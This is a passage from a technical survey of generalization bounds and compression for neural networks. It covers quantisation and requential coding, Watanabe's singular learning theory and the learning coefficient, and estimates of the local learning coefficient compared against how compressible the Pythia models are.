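Lotfi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds for language models that beat guessing, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained models inside a random slice, as Li and colleagues had, but within a space of low-rank updates, which are products of two thin matrices. Low-rank updates alone gave vacuous bounds on how often the model predicts the wrong next token (a word or part of a word). The 2023 bounds counted each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language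 Models* (2024) counts each token instead, and having far more examples allows longer descriptions of the model. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues rounded every weight to four bits to obtain useful bounds for models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

### How far rounding can go

Quantisation, which rounds a trained network's weights, is the most common way to compress language models. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods reach about four bits per weight with little loss of performance. One of these methods, GPTQ, is derived from Optimal Brain Surgeon and uses the Hessian to adjust the other weights after rounding some of them.

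Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that rounding a model's weights after training does more damage the more data the model has seen. Past some point, additional training data made the rounded model worse. This fits the idea that a network tolerates less rounding when its weights hold more information. Training with coarse weights from the start avoids part of the problem. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 restricts each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits, and its developers reported that at three billion parameters its results were close to those of ordinary models.

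Rounding has a basic flaw as a measure of what a network has learned. Each weight takes at least one bit, so the description grows with the size of the network even if the network has learned nothing. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples. The random seed and those examples describe the model completely, but its weights are neither sparse nor low-rank, and rounding them too far changes the output.

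### Describing the training instead of the weights

Qiu and colleagues therefore encode the process that trained the network. An older method, prequential coding, uses the partly trained network to compress the training data, then sends the compressed data so that the receiver can repeat the training. But most of that message encodes random details in the data that the network never learns.

Requential coding leaves those details out. Sender and receiver start with identical copies of a "student" network and the same random number generator. At each step the student generates a numbered list of possible training texts. The sender also has a "teacher", a network trained on real data, and uses it to pick a text so that the choices follow the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen text. The receiver regenerates the text from this number and performs the same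 training step. When the student's distribution is close to the teacher's, almost any text on the list is suitable and the number takes only a few bits. It takes more bits when the distributions differ.

In tests with 100 million parameters and two billion training tokens, the requential code took less than four bits per parameter, while the prequential code was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter descriptions, across a hundredfold increase in parameters. Qiu and colleagues concede that part of this advantage comes from the extra computation that larger models use.

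The resulting guarantees are the strongest so far for language models with billions of parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the leading term of the bound adds 1.5 to the training loss if each parameter takes four bits, and 0.4 if it takes one. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 10.8. Qiu and colleagues get near one bit per parameter, and the number of bits per parameter falls as models grow. If this trend continues, the bound on the gap between training loss and population loss will shrink to zero. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that learn from automatically checked answers.

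The guarantee applies to the student, which is only an approximation of a normally trained model. The code also never gets shorter during training, even when the student forgets something, so it may overstate what the final network contains. Nobody sends models this way, because choosing the texts can take exponentially long, and Qiu and colleagues only calculate how long the message would be. The receiver's task is feasible, but it takes nearly as much computation as training the network.

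## Singular learning theory: complexity as volume, 1999 to 2022

The classical description length of (d/2) log₂ n bits for d weights and n examples does not hold for neural networks. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), the mathematician Sumio Watanabe found the number that replaces d/2, which depends on how fast the volume of near-optimal weight settings shrinks as the allowed error goes to zero. Watanabe and his students built singular learning theory on this result, and around 2020 a group at the University of Melbourne began applying it to deep learning.

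### Why classical statistics fails for networks

Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different weights must give different predictions, which makes the weights identifiable, and every small change to the weights must affect the predictions to first order. The Fisher information matrix tests for such first-order effects. It has one entry for each pair of weights. For a network f that predicts a number, the entry for weights wᵢ and wⱼ is proportional to the average over all inputs of

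(∂f/∂wᵢ) · (∂f/∂wⱼ).

The matrix is degenerate if moving the weights in some direction leaves the output unchanged to first order for every input. An identifiable model can still have a degenerate matrix. In y = w³x, every w gives a different line, but moving w from 0 to 0.01 changes the slope by only 0.000001. A model is singular if it is not identifiable or if its matrix is degenerate.

In a regular model, the posterior narrows around the best weights as data accumulate, and its shape approaches a normal distribution with a width proportional to 1/√n. Gideon Schwarz used this fact in 1978 to derive the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which scores a model by

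n × training loss + (d/2) ln n.

Lower scores are better, so each extra weight has to improve the fit by at least ½ ln n to be worth including.

The posterior of a singular model may never take this shape. If the network is y = a·b·x and the target is y = x, the posterior stays spread along the curve ab = 1 however many examples there are. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution of the same curvature, which here means dividing by zero, because the loss has no curvature along ab = 1. Murfet, Wei and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that selecting models by BIC would almost always rule out a large network, but that this is no argument against large networks, because BIC's derivation doesn't apply to them.

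Murfet and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation on small ReLU networks. They measured the constant C, where the error on new data is about C/n. In one of the deeper networks, C was 0.8 when they sampled the weights of the last two layers from the posterior and 2.0 when they used a single best setting. With the Laplace approximation, C was about 1,400 for the last layer alone and infinite for the last two layers. They had expected the approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, so singularities may not explain all of the failure.

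### Dead, disconnected and duplicate neurons

A network with two neurons and four weights is enough to show where the free directions come from:

f(x) = a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0.

A neuron is dead if it gives the same output for every input. If b = 0, the first neuron always outputs zero, so a can take any value. In a ReLU network, a bias can also make a neuron dead. If x lies between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(wx − 5) always outputs zero when w is below 5, so small changes to its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight leave the network's function unchanged.

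If the first neuron's outgoing weight a is zero, the neuron is disconnected, so b can take any value without changing the network's output.

Two neurons are duplicates if they compute the same function. If b = d, the output is (a + c)·tanh(bx), so a and c affect it only through their sum. Raising a by 1 and lowering c by 1 leaves the output unchanged.

Each case makes the Fisher matrix degenerate. A dead or disconnected neuron produces a row of zeros, and duplicates produce two identical rows.

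These cases overlap. If the target is y = 0, the perfect solutions form six planes in the four-dimensional weight space: a = c = 0, a = d = 0, b = c = 0, b = d = 0, and two planes on which the neurons cancel (d = b with c = −a, and d = −b with c = a). All six pass through the origin. A typical point on one of the planes has two free directions. From the origin, the weights can move along any of the planes without raising the loss, but a step that combines movements along two of them usually raises it.

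Some free directions, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, exist at both good and bad solutions. Murfet told Filan that such symmetries are boring, and that the theory is interesting because different solutions have different degeneracies. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) lists other singular models, including mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models, and argues that any model designed to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

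### The volume law

Let K(w) be the excess loss of a weight setting w, meaning its population loss minus the lowest population loss that the network can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings with an excess loss of at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and m is its multiplicity, a positive whole number. Urdshals and colleagues state the law for any non-negative analytic function, which is one that a power series describes exactly around each point. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it inside a small ball around one trained setting, which gives a local version of λ. They also translate it into bits. Specifying the near-optimal settings takes about λ more bits each time ε is halved.

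Four tiny linear networks show what λ and m measure. The target is always zero and the inputs are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1. The last two columns give the number of bits needed to specify the near-optimal region within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Network | Excess loss | λ | m | Bits at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
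| w₁x, with w₂ unused | w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| w₁w₂x | w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| w₁w₂w₂x | w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal region is a disc of radius √ε. At ε = 0.01 it covers one part in 127 of the square, and log₂ 127 is 7.0. For w₁²w₂², the region is a cross along the two axes, where |w₁w₂| is at most √ε. It covers a share

√ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε))

of the square, which is 33% at ε = 0.01 and 5.6% at ε = 0.0001. By then the disc covers less than one part in 12,000.

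The losses w₁² and w₁²w₂² have the same λ, but the low-loss region of the second, a cross, has more volume than that of the first, a strip around a single line. The ratio of their volumes grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, and this logarithmic factor corresponds to the multiplicity m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss rises so slowly as w₂ moves away from 0 that the region around the line w₂ = 0 dominates the volume.

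Curvature affects only the constant c, which matters less as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the very flat bowl 0.01·(w₁² + w₂²) takes 0.3 bits to specify and the valley w₁² takes 3.3, so the bowl looks simpler. At ε = 0.0001 they are nearly equal, at 7.0 and 6.6 bits. At ε = 0.000001 the bowl takes 13.6 bits and the valley 10.0. A valley eventually has more volume than a bowl as ε shrinks, however flat the bowl is. How small ε must be depends on the constants, which the theory doesn't provide for real networks.

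The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against flatness, because Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the local λ unchanged. At every point on the curve ab = 1, for example, λ is 1/2, although the curvature varies widely. The theory considers only a bounded region of weight space, so Dinh and colleagues' other objection, that every minimum has infinite volume, doesn't apply either.

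In a regular model λ is always d/2, but in a singular one it depends on the target. The network w₁w₂w₂x has λ = 1/4 when the target is y = 0 and 1/2 when the target is y = x. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for networks with 21 weights on three increasingly complicated targets and got 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. The estimates increase as predicted, but the differences are smaller than the standard deviations of the first two. For the most complicated target, λ would be 8 if the loss were quadratic in every direction that changes the function. Murfet and colleagues conclude from their much lower estimate that the loss is not quadratic in all of these directions, but the gap might also mean that the sampling missed part of the posterior.

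### Resolution of singularities

If the excess loss is a product of powers, λ follows directly from the exponents. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the strip around w₁ = 0 has width proportional to ε^(1/2) and the strip around w₂ = 0 has width proportional to ε^(1/4). The second strip shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so it determines the volume, and λ is the smaller exponent of ε, 1/4. If several exponents tie for smallest, m is the number that tie.

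Watanabe's formal definition uses a zeta function, the integral of K(w)^z over the weights. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) still uses an equivalent one. For K(w) = w₁²w₂², the integral over weights between 0 and 1 is 1/(2z + 1)². It becomes infinite at z = −1/2, which gives λ = 1/2, and the square in the denominator gives m = 2. For w₁²w₂⁴, the integral is 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). It becomes infinite at both z = −1/2 and z = −1/4, and the value closer to zero determines λ, so λ = 1/4.

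Most losses are sums rather than products, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of coordinates can turn any analytic function, around each point, into a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that is never zero. The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with all the directions through it, so that branches crossing there at different angles no longer meet. Complicated crossings take several blow-ups, but always finitely many.

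The loss w₁² + w₂² needs only one. Set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, so that v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. Then

K = u²(1 + v²).

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only u matters. But the new coordinates distort areas. A small patch of size du·dv corresponds to an area of |u|·du·dv in the original square, so there is less volume near u = 0 than it seems. If a coordinate appears in K with power 2k and in the distortion with power h, its exponent is

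(h + 1)/(2k),

and λ is the smallest of these over all coordinates and patches. Here h = 1 and k = 1, so λ = 1, as the area of the disc already showed.

For the network with two tanh neurons and a target of zero, the loss near the origin behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe found coordinates p, q, r and s in which this becomes p²q⁶r² times a positive factor, with a volume distortion of |pq³r|. The exponents are 1 for p, 4/6 for q and 1 for r, and λ is the smallest of these, 2/3. A regular model with four weights would have λ = 2. Murfet and colleagues regard 2λ, here 4/3, as the only geometrically meaningful count of effective weights.

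Hironaka's theorem guarantees that λ exists and is rational for every analytic loss. A simpler argument shows that λ is at most d/2. Near a minimum, the loss rises no faster than a constant times the squared distance, so the near-optimal region contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε and whose volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2).

The coordinates are known to exist, but finding them is much harder. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), Watanabe lists the models for which mathematicians have worked out the learning coefficient λ, including some small neural networks, deep linear networks and several kinds of mixtures. If the loss is a sum of terms with separate weights, its λ is the sum of the terms' λ values, and if it is a product of such terms, its λ is the smallest of them. In *Real Log Canonical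 Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, Kurumadani (2024) notes that no broadly applicable method exists. Researchers therefore have to estimate λ for large networks by sampling.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner's free energy is the negative natural logarithm of the average probability of the data over all weight settings, with the average taken according to the prior. It is also the length, in units of about 1.44 bits, of the code the learner would use to transmit the data.

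The volume law determines how the free energy grows. Leaving aside random differences between training and population loss, the posterior gives a setting with excess loss K a probability e^(−nK) times that of an equally favoured perfect one. With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.37 for an excess loss of 0.0001 but only about one in 22,000 for 0.001. So essentially only settings with an excess loss up to about 1/n matter, and their volume is V(1/n). Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives

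F ≈ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

where L is the average loss of the best setting on the n examples. The terms left out stay bounded as n grows. If λ = d/2 and m = 1, this is BIC.

Watanabe's proof has to show that random differences between training and population loss don't invalidate this argument. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the weights lie in a bounded region, that the prior is smooth and is positive around the best weights, and that the loss is analytic in the weights. The theorem applies to a fixed network as n goes to infinity.

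The loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic, because the ReLU has a kink at zero. Murfet and colleagues concede that it is strictly incorrect to speak of a learning coefficient, λ, for these networks. When they replaced the ReLU with a nearly identical smooth function, their estimates of λ changed by less than 0.005, so the kink may not matter much in practice.

A more serious restriction is that the 1999 theorem assumes some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe later replaced this with a weaker assumption, that near the best weights, the average squared excess loss per example is at most a constant times the average excess loss. This condition holds if the network can represent the true distribution or if the model is regular. It can fail when neither is true, as is usual for networks trained on photographs or text.

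The free energy also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant, so it is zero wherever the matrix is degenerate. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe showed that the free energy has the same form as BIC under this prior and is far smaller under a positive one. A singular model's advantage therefore comes from giving higher prior probability to functions with more near-optimal weight settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues observed the same unequal probabilities across functions when they drew weights at random.

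### Error on new data

The free energy also gives the learner's error on new data. Encoding n examples is equivalent to predicting them one at a time, each from the earlier ones. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the increase in free energy from n to n + 1. The term λ ln n increases by about λ/n, so

expected excess population loss ≈ λ/n.

For the two tanh neurons with target zero, λ/n is 0.00067 after 1,000 examples, compared with 0.002 for a regular model with four weights. If the network can't represent the true distribution but the condition on the squared excess loss holds, λ/n is added to the loss of the best setting.

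This result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but ordinary training produces a single weight setting. The setting that fits the data best, with or without a prior, has error C/n, and Murfet and colleagues note that C is generally larger than λ in singular models. The extra freedom also lets a single setting fit random noise in the training examples, while averaging over many settings cancels some of this out. So the theorem doesn't show that degeneracy helps a network trained in the usual way.

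In Watanabe's formulas, the gap between training loss and population loss is 2ν/n rather than λ/n. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the loss on each example varies across the settings in the posterior. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, both λ and ν equal d/2. In a singular model they can differ, so a small λ alone doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### How the posterior changes with more data

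Different regions of weight space can contain solutions with different losses and learning coefficients. Watanabe shows that the free energy of the whole space is approximately that of the best region, the one with the lowest

nL + λ ln n.

The posterior concentrates there. Suppose one region contains a simple solution with λ = 10, and another contains a more complex one with λ = 50 and a loss that is lower by 0.02. The complex solution saves 0.02n on the data but adds 40 ln n for its complexity:

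| Examples | Saving on the data | Added complexity | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 276 | Simple, by 256 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 368 | Simple, by 168 |
| 19,800 | 396 | 396 | About equal |
| 30,000 | 600 | 412 | Complex, by 188 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 461 | Complex, by 1,539 |

Over roughly 500 examples, centred on about 19,800, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. A regular model has no such jumps because its posterior only narrows around one point.

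The simple solution dominates the posterior for longer than is best for prediction. By the λ/n rule, its excess loss relative to the best possible setting is 0.02 + 10/n, while that of the complex solution is 50/n, so the complex solution predicts better beyond 2,000 examples. At 10,000 examples, its excess loss would be 0.005, but the posterior is still concentrated on the simple solution, with an excess loss of 0.021. Watanabe notes this mismatch in general terms. It arises because the free energy adds up the prediction errors from the first example on, including the many early ones when the complex solution did worse.

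Degeneracy also determines which solutions the posterior favours when their loss is the same. For the two tanh neurons with target zero, λ is 2/3 at the origin and 1 at typical points on the six planes. The posterior odds in favour of the region around the origin therefore grow like n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, the odds are 100 to 1 at a million examples, even though every point on the planes gives exactly the right function.

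These examples also leave out the bounded terms. If those terms favoured the simple solution by 100, the switch would come at about 25,300 training examples instead of 19,800. They could be much larger in a network with millions of weights. Murfet told Filan that the formula alone therefore can't establish that jumps occur in real systems, even small ones. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples.

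### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

In Watanabe's theory, learning means that the posterior changes as more examples arrive, whereas SGD changes a single weight setting. Murfet told Filan that one might expect similar stages in both processes, but that no rigorous argument links the two. In 2020, Murfet and colleagues listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an open problem, and cited work suggesting that SGD, which chooses examples at random, may eventually sample from something like the posterior.

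Even if it does, the theory doesn't give the number of steps this would take. A posterior depends only on the network, the prior and the data, so the free energy doesn't include the amount of computation the search takes. An ideal Bayesian learner could learn full parity, for example, though gradient descent gets almost no signal from it.

The λ/n rule also doesn't match how large models improve with data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models falls roughly as n^(−0.1) when data are the limiting factor. By that rule, ten times as much data lowers the loss by about 20%, whereas the λ/n rule predicts a 90% reduction in the excess loss. This may be because language models are far from the large-n limit and keep moving to solutions with lower loss and higher λ. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the power laws may instead be a sign of new phenomena that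 arise when a network can't represent the true distribution.

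## Measuring degeneracy and testing it against compression, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator for the local learning coefficient (LLC), the version of λ for the region around one trained weight setting w*. The method moves the weights at random near w* and measures how much the loss rises on average. In 2025 Urdshals and colleagues used LLC estimates to test whether networks with a lower λ are easier to compress.

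### How the estimator works

The estimator follows from the volume law. Let K be the rise in loss above its value at w*. Suppose one draws weights near w* with a probability proportional to e^(−nβK), where n is the number of examples and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. By the volume law, the volume of settings with a rise close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1), leaving out the logarithmic factor. Multiplying this by e^(−nβK) gives a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Therefore

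λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the drawn weights − loss at w*).

With nβ = 1,000 and a single weight, K = w² gives an average rise of 0.0005, so λ is 0.5. K = w⁴ gives 0.00025, so λ is 0.25. The steeper K = 100w² also gives 0.0005, because the draws stay closer to the minimum. The estimate therefore depends on the exponent, not the curvature.

Any β would work in principle, but in Watanabe's theory the average loss matches the leading terms of the free energy when β = 1/ln n. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate, λ-hat, of about 11.

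Drawing weights from the whole weight space would require finding all the good regions first. Lau and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty of (γ/2)·|w − w*|², which works like a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*. They draw the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD is SGD with added noise. In each step, the weights change by

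(η/2)·[−nβ·∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size, ∇L(w) is the gradient on a small batch, and the noise in each weight has variance η. The whole procedure is:

1. Compute the loss at w* on the full dataset.
2. Starting from w*, draw a batch, record its loss and take one noisy step.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, until the recorded losses stop rising.
4. Average the later losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

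Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

### Settings and failures

The settings can push the estimate in either direction:

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The weights don't get far enough from w*, and λ-hat is too low | Numerical errors make λ-hat too high or infinite |
| Number of steps | The loss is still rising, and λ-hat is too low | Wasted computation |
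| Pull γ | The weights may drift to a region with lower loss, and λ-hat can be negative | The pull drowns out the loss, and λ-hat says little about the landscape |

Lau and colleagues choose the step size using a diagnostic from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each step depending on its numerical error. They recommend settings at which that method would accept 90 to 95% of the steps. If the rate is lower, the steps should be smaller, although their paper mistakenly states the opposite.

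A strong pull can also bias the estimate without any visible sign of failure. In a direction with curvature h, perfect sampling would add ½ to λ-hat if there were no pull. With the pull, it adds

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

If nβh is much larger than γ, this is still about ½. If nβh is much smaller, the direction contributes almost nothing to the estimate, even though the loss along it is an ordinary quadratic. With finite settings, the estimator therefore cannot distinguish a free direction from one that is quite flat.

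The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training usually hasn't reached. If the loss still slopes downwards in some direction, the sampled weights can have a lower loss than w*, which can make λ-hat negative. Small batches make sampling practical for large datasets, but Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that using them gives up the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, so the accuracy of the estimates has to be tested by experiment.

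### Checks against known values

The original experiments recovered known values only for toy models with two weights. Furman and Lau therefore compared SGLD with a slower method that computes each gradient on the full dataset. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Both methods use the same formula for λ-hat, so their agreement supports the use of small batches but doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

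Deep linear networks are a better test. They have no activation function, so they multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their λ. A network with ten inputs, two hidden neurons and five outputs has 30 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 15. If one hidden neuron is enough to represent the target, the formula gives λ = 9. For random deep linear networks, λ tends to fall as layers are added, even though the number of weights rises.

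Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million weights and reported 545 runs. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range. They stayed accurate when w* was a minimum found by SGD rather than the exact solution used to generate the data. But the sampler's settings had to change with network size, and some runs failed because the weights grew without limit. Each run on the largest networks took 50,000 steps, and only the last 10% counted toward the estimate.

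Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the smallest LLC of any perfect solution, whereas the experiment measured the LLC at one randomly chosen solution. Lau and colleagues expected the two values to be close but could not be certain. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) found cases where the two seem to differ. The global λ of their deep linear networks was always 200, but the LLC estimates drifted as the architecture changed. On 14 smaller linear networks, with λ between 9 and 25, they recovered 99% of the true value on average. This result independently supports the estimator, but they used the known values to help tune the sampler, which is impossible for a network whose λ is unknown.

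Another experiment tested the rescaling objection to flatness. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which doesn't change the function the network computes, and λ-hat stayed the same. To get this result, they adjusted the sampler's step size for each weight by hand to match the rescaling. In practice, the sampler would have to learn these adjustments.

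The true λ is unknown for ordinary nonlinear networks, so researchers can check only whether the relative values of λ-hat make sense. A network with 1,863,690 weights, trained on handwritten digits, had a λ-hat of around 1,000, which varied little over 80 training runs. It was lower when Lau and colleagues trained the network with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find regions with many good solutions. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower λ-hat and better accuracy on new images.

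### Short names for large volumes

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to compression with a two-part code, which transmits a network and then the data encoded using that network. The free energy already gives a code length with the same leading term, λ ln n. But that code averages over all weight settings, whereas compressing a model requires specifying a single network.

The code works as follows. Sender and receiver know the architecture and agree on a finite list of reference functions, such that every function the network can compute is within a small error ε of one on the list. They give each reference function a name whose length depends on the share of weight space that computes it to within ε:

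length of name = log₂(total volume / volume of that share).

A function that takes up one eighth of the weight space gets a three-bit name, and one that takes up 1/1,024 gets a ten-bit name. The sender finds the function that fits the data best, transmits the name of the nearest reference function, and then uses that reference function to encode the data.

As with rounding weights, the best choice of ε is around 1/n. The volume law then gives the redundancy, which is the number of extra bits compared with a sender who knows the true distribution:

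λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log₂ n + a bounded term.

The theorem shows that such a code exists, but it gives no practical way to list the reference functions of a large network. Like Watanabe's 1999 theorem, it assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each chunk of training text as one example, but this doesn't cover later training on instructions or rewards.

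A short name means that a function is simple for this particular architecture, which need not match any general notion of simplicity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x).

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as f₁(x) = x, and f₂ a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ is 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ is 1/16. With a million examples, the leading term is 10 bits for the simple function and 1.25 bits for the lookup table. The example is contrived because the lookup table is built into the model, but it shows that a low λ doesn't by itself imply a short program.

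### From volume to bits per weight

Practical compression rounds weights to a grid instead of naming functions. Suppose the grid has spacing h in each of d directions, so each of its cells has volume h^d. Urdshals and colleagues require this to be no larger than the volume of the low-loss region, which is about ε^λ. The largest allowed spacing is then ε^(λ/d), and storing a weight takes

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits.

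For ε = 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), this is 5 bits per weight if λ/d = 0.5, as in a regular model, and 0.5 bits if λ/d = 0.05. A code can reach 0.5 bits per weight only by describing many weights together.

The formula has a more basic problem, because a grid cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region and still not fit inside it. For example, if there are two weights and K = w₁², then w₂ does not affect the loss and λ/d is 0.25. If each weight ranges over an interval of length 1, the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight for ε = 2⁻¹⁰, or a grid spacing of about 0.18. Rounding can then move w₁ by up to 0.09, which raises the loss by up to 0.0078, eight times the allowed amount. Staying within the tolerance requires a spacing of 1/16, or four bits per weight.

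The example wastes bits because the grid is as fine for w₂ as for w₁. A better code would use four bits for w₁ and none for w₂. In a real network the free directions usually combine many weights, so anyone designing such a code would first have to find them. Urdshals and colleagues therefore describe the volume comparison as a "surrogate" for checking that the cell fits. The comparison gives a reason to expect that a lower λ makes a network easier to round, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular rounding scheme will work.

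### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested this expectation on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used copies saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, from models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They excluded later copies because the original training appeared to become unstable.

Their rounding scheme clips every weight to between −m and m, then rounds it to one of a set of evenly spaced values. They chose m to minimize the loss. For each saved model, they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and they estimated λ separately with SGLD. A tolerance of 0.5 is generous, since it allows the probability the model gives the correct next token to fall by 39% on average. They chose it because the loss began to rise steeply around there, but other tolerances gave similar curves.

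As training progressed, λ-hat rose and the models needed finer grids. For each model size, a straight line fitted the relation between λ-hat and the number of grid intervals with an R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is a perfect fit. But these fits cover only selected ranges of training. Urdshals and colleagues plotted some saved models without including them in the fits. They also omitted the models with 14 and 70 million weights at step 90,000, because their rounding algorithm failed there. The R² therefore describes how close to linear the relation is within the selected ranges, and doesn't measure how well λ-hat predicts compressibility over all of training.

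The straight line also differs from the formula's prediction, which is that the number of intervals should grow exponentially with λ. The formula makes the number of bits proportional to λ, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of intervals. The difference may not matter much, because an exponential curve can look straight over a narrow range.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, so raising λ by 300 in the largest model should add about 0.00000004 bits per weight, too little to change the grid noticeably. Either the true λ is vastly larger than the estimate, or the formula, which holds as ε goes to zero, doesn't apply at such a large tolerance, or both.

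The sampler's settings make an underestimate very likely. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so by the formula for the pull, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes only half its proper share, and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes 1%. They also ran only 100 to 200 steps per chain, compared with up to 50,000 for the deep linear networks. A single estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia processor. They acknowledge that the values are unrealistic, and that the β recommended by theory is too small for stable estimates in these models. They assume that the bias stays similar throughout training, so that comparisons between a model's saved copies remain meaningful.

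### Other kinds of compression

The appendices report several other ways of compressing or disturbing the models:

| Method | Relation to λ-hat |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Models with a higher λ-hat need finer grids, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorising weight matrices | Models with a higher λ-hat mostly need more parameters; no further rise late in training for the largest model |
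| Noise proportional to each weight | Models with a higher λ-hat mostly tolerate less noise |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | No comparison, because the loss curves were too irregular |

Factorising replaces a large weight matrix with a product of thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a factorised version that keeps 100 components has about 200,000. Urdshals and colleagues factorised only some layers and left alone the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. Those matrices hold most of the weights in the smallest models, so factorising could hardly shrink these models.

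To test pruning, they removed randomly chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the text, and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps. This test differs from the others because retraining can move the weights to a new solution, whereas λ-hat describes the region around the old one.

The result for noise of equal size is awkward, since adding noise around w* seems closest to what the estimator does. Urdshals and colleagues think it is probably because the weights grow during training, and the same noise affects larger weights less. The two procedures also measure different things. For small noise, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, so the steepest directions dominate it. SGLD makes smaller moves in steep directions, so no single direction can add more than about ½ to λ-hat.

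### Could training time explain both?

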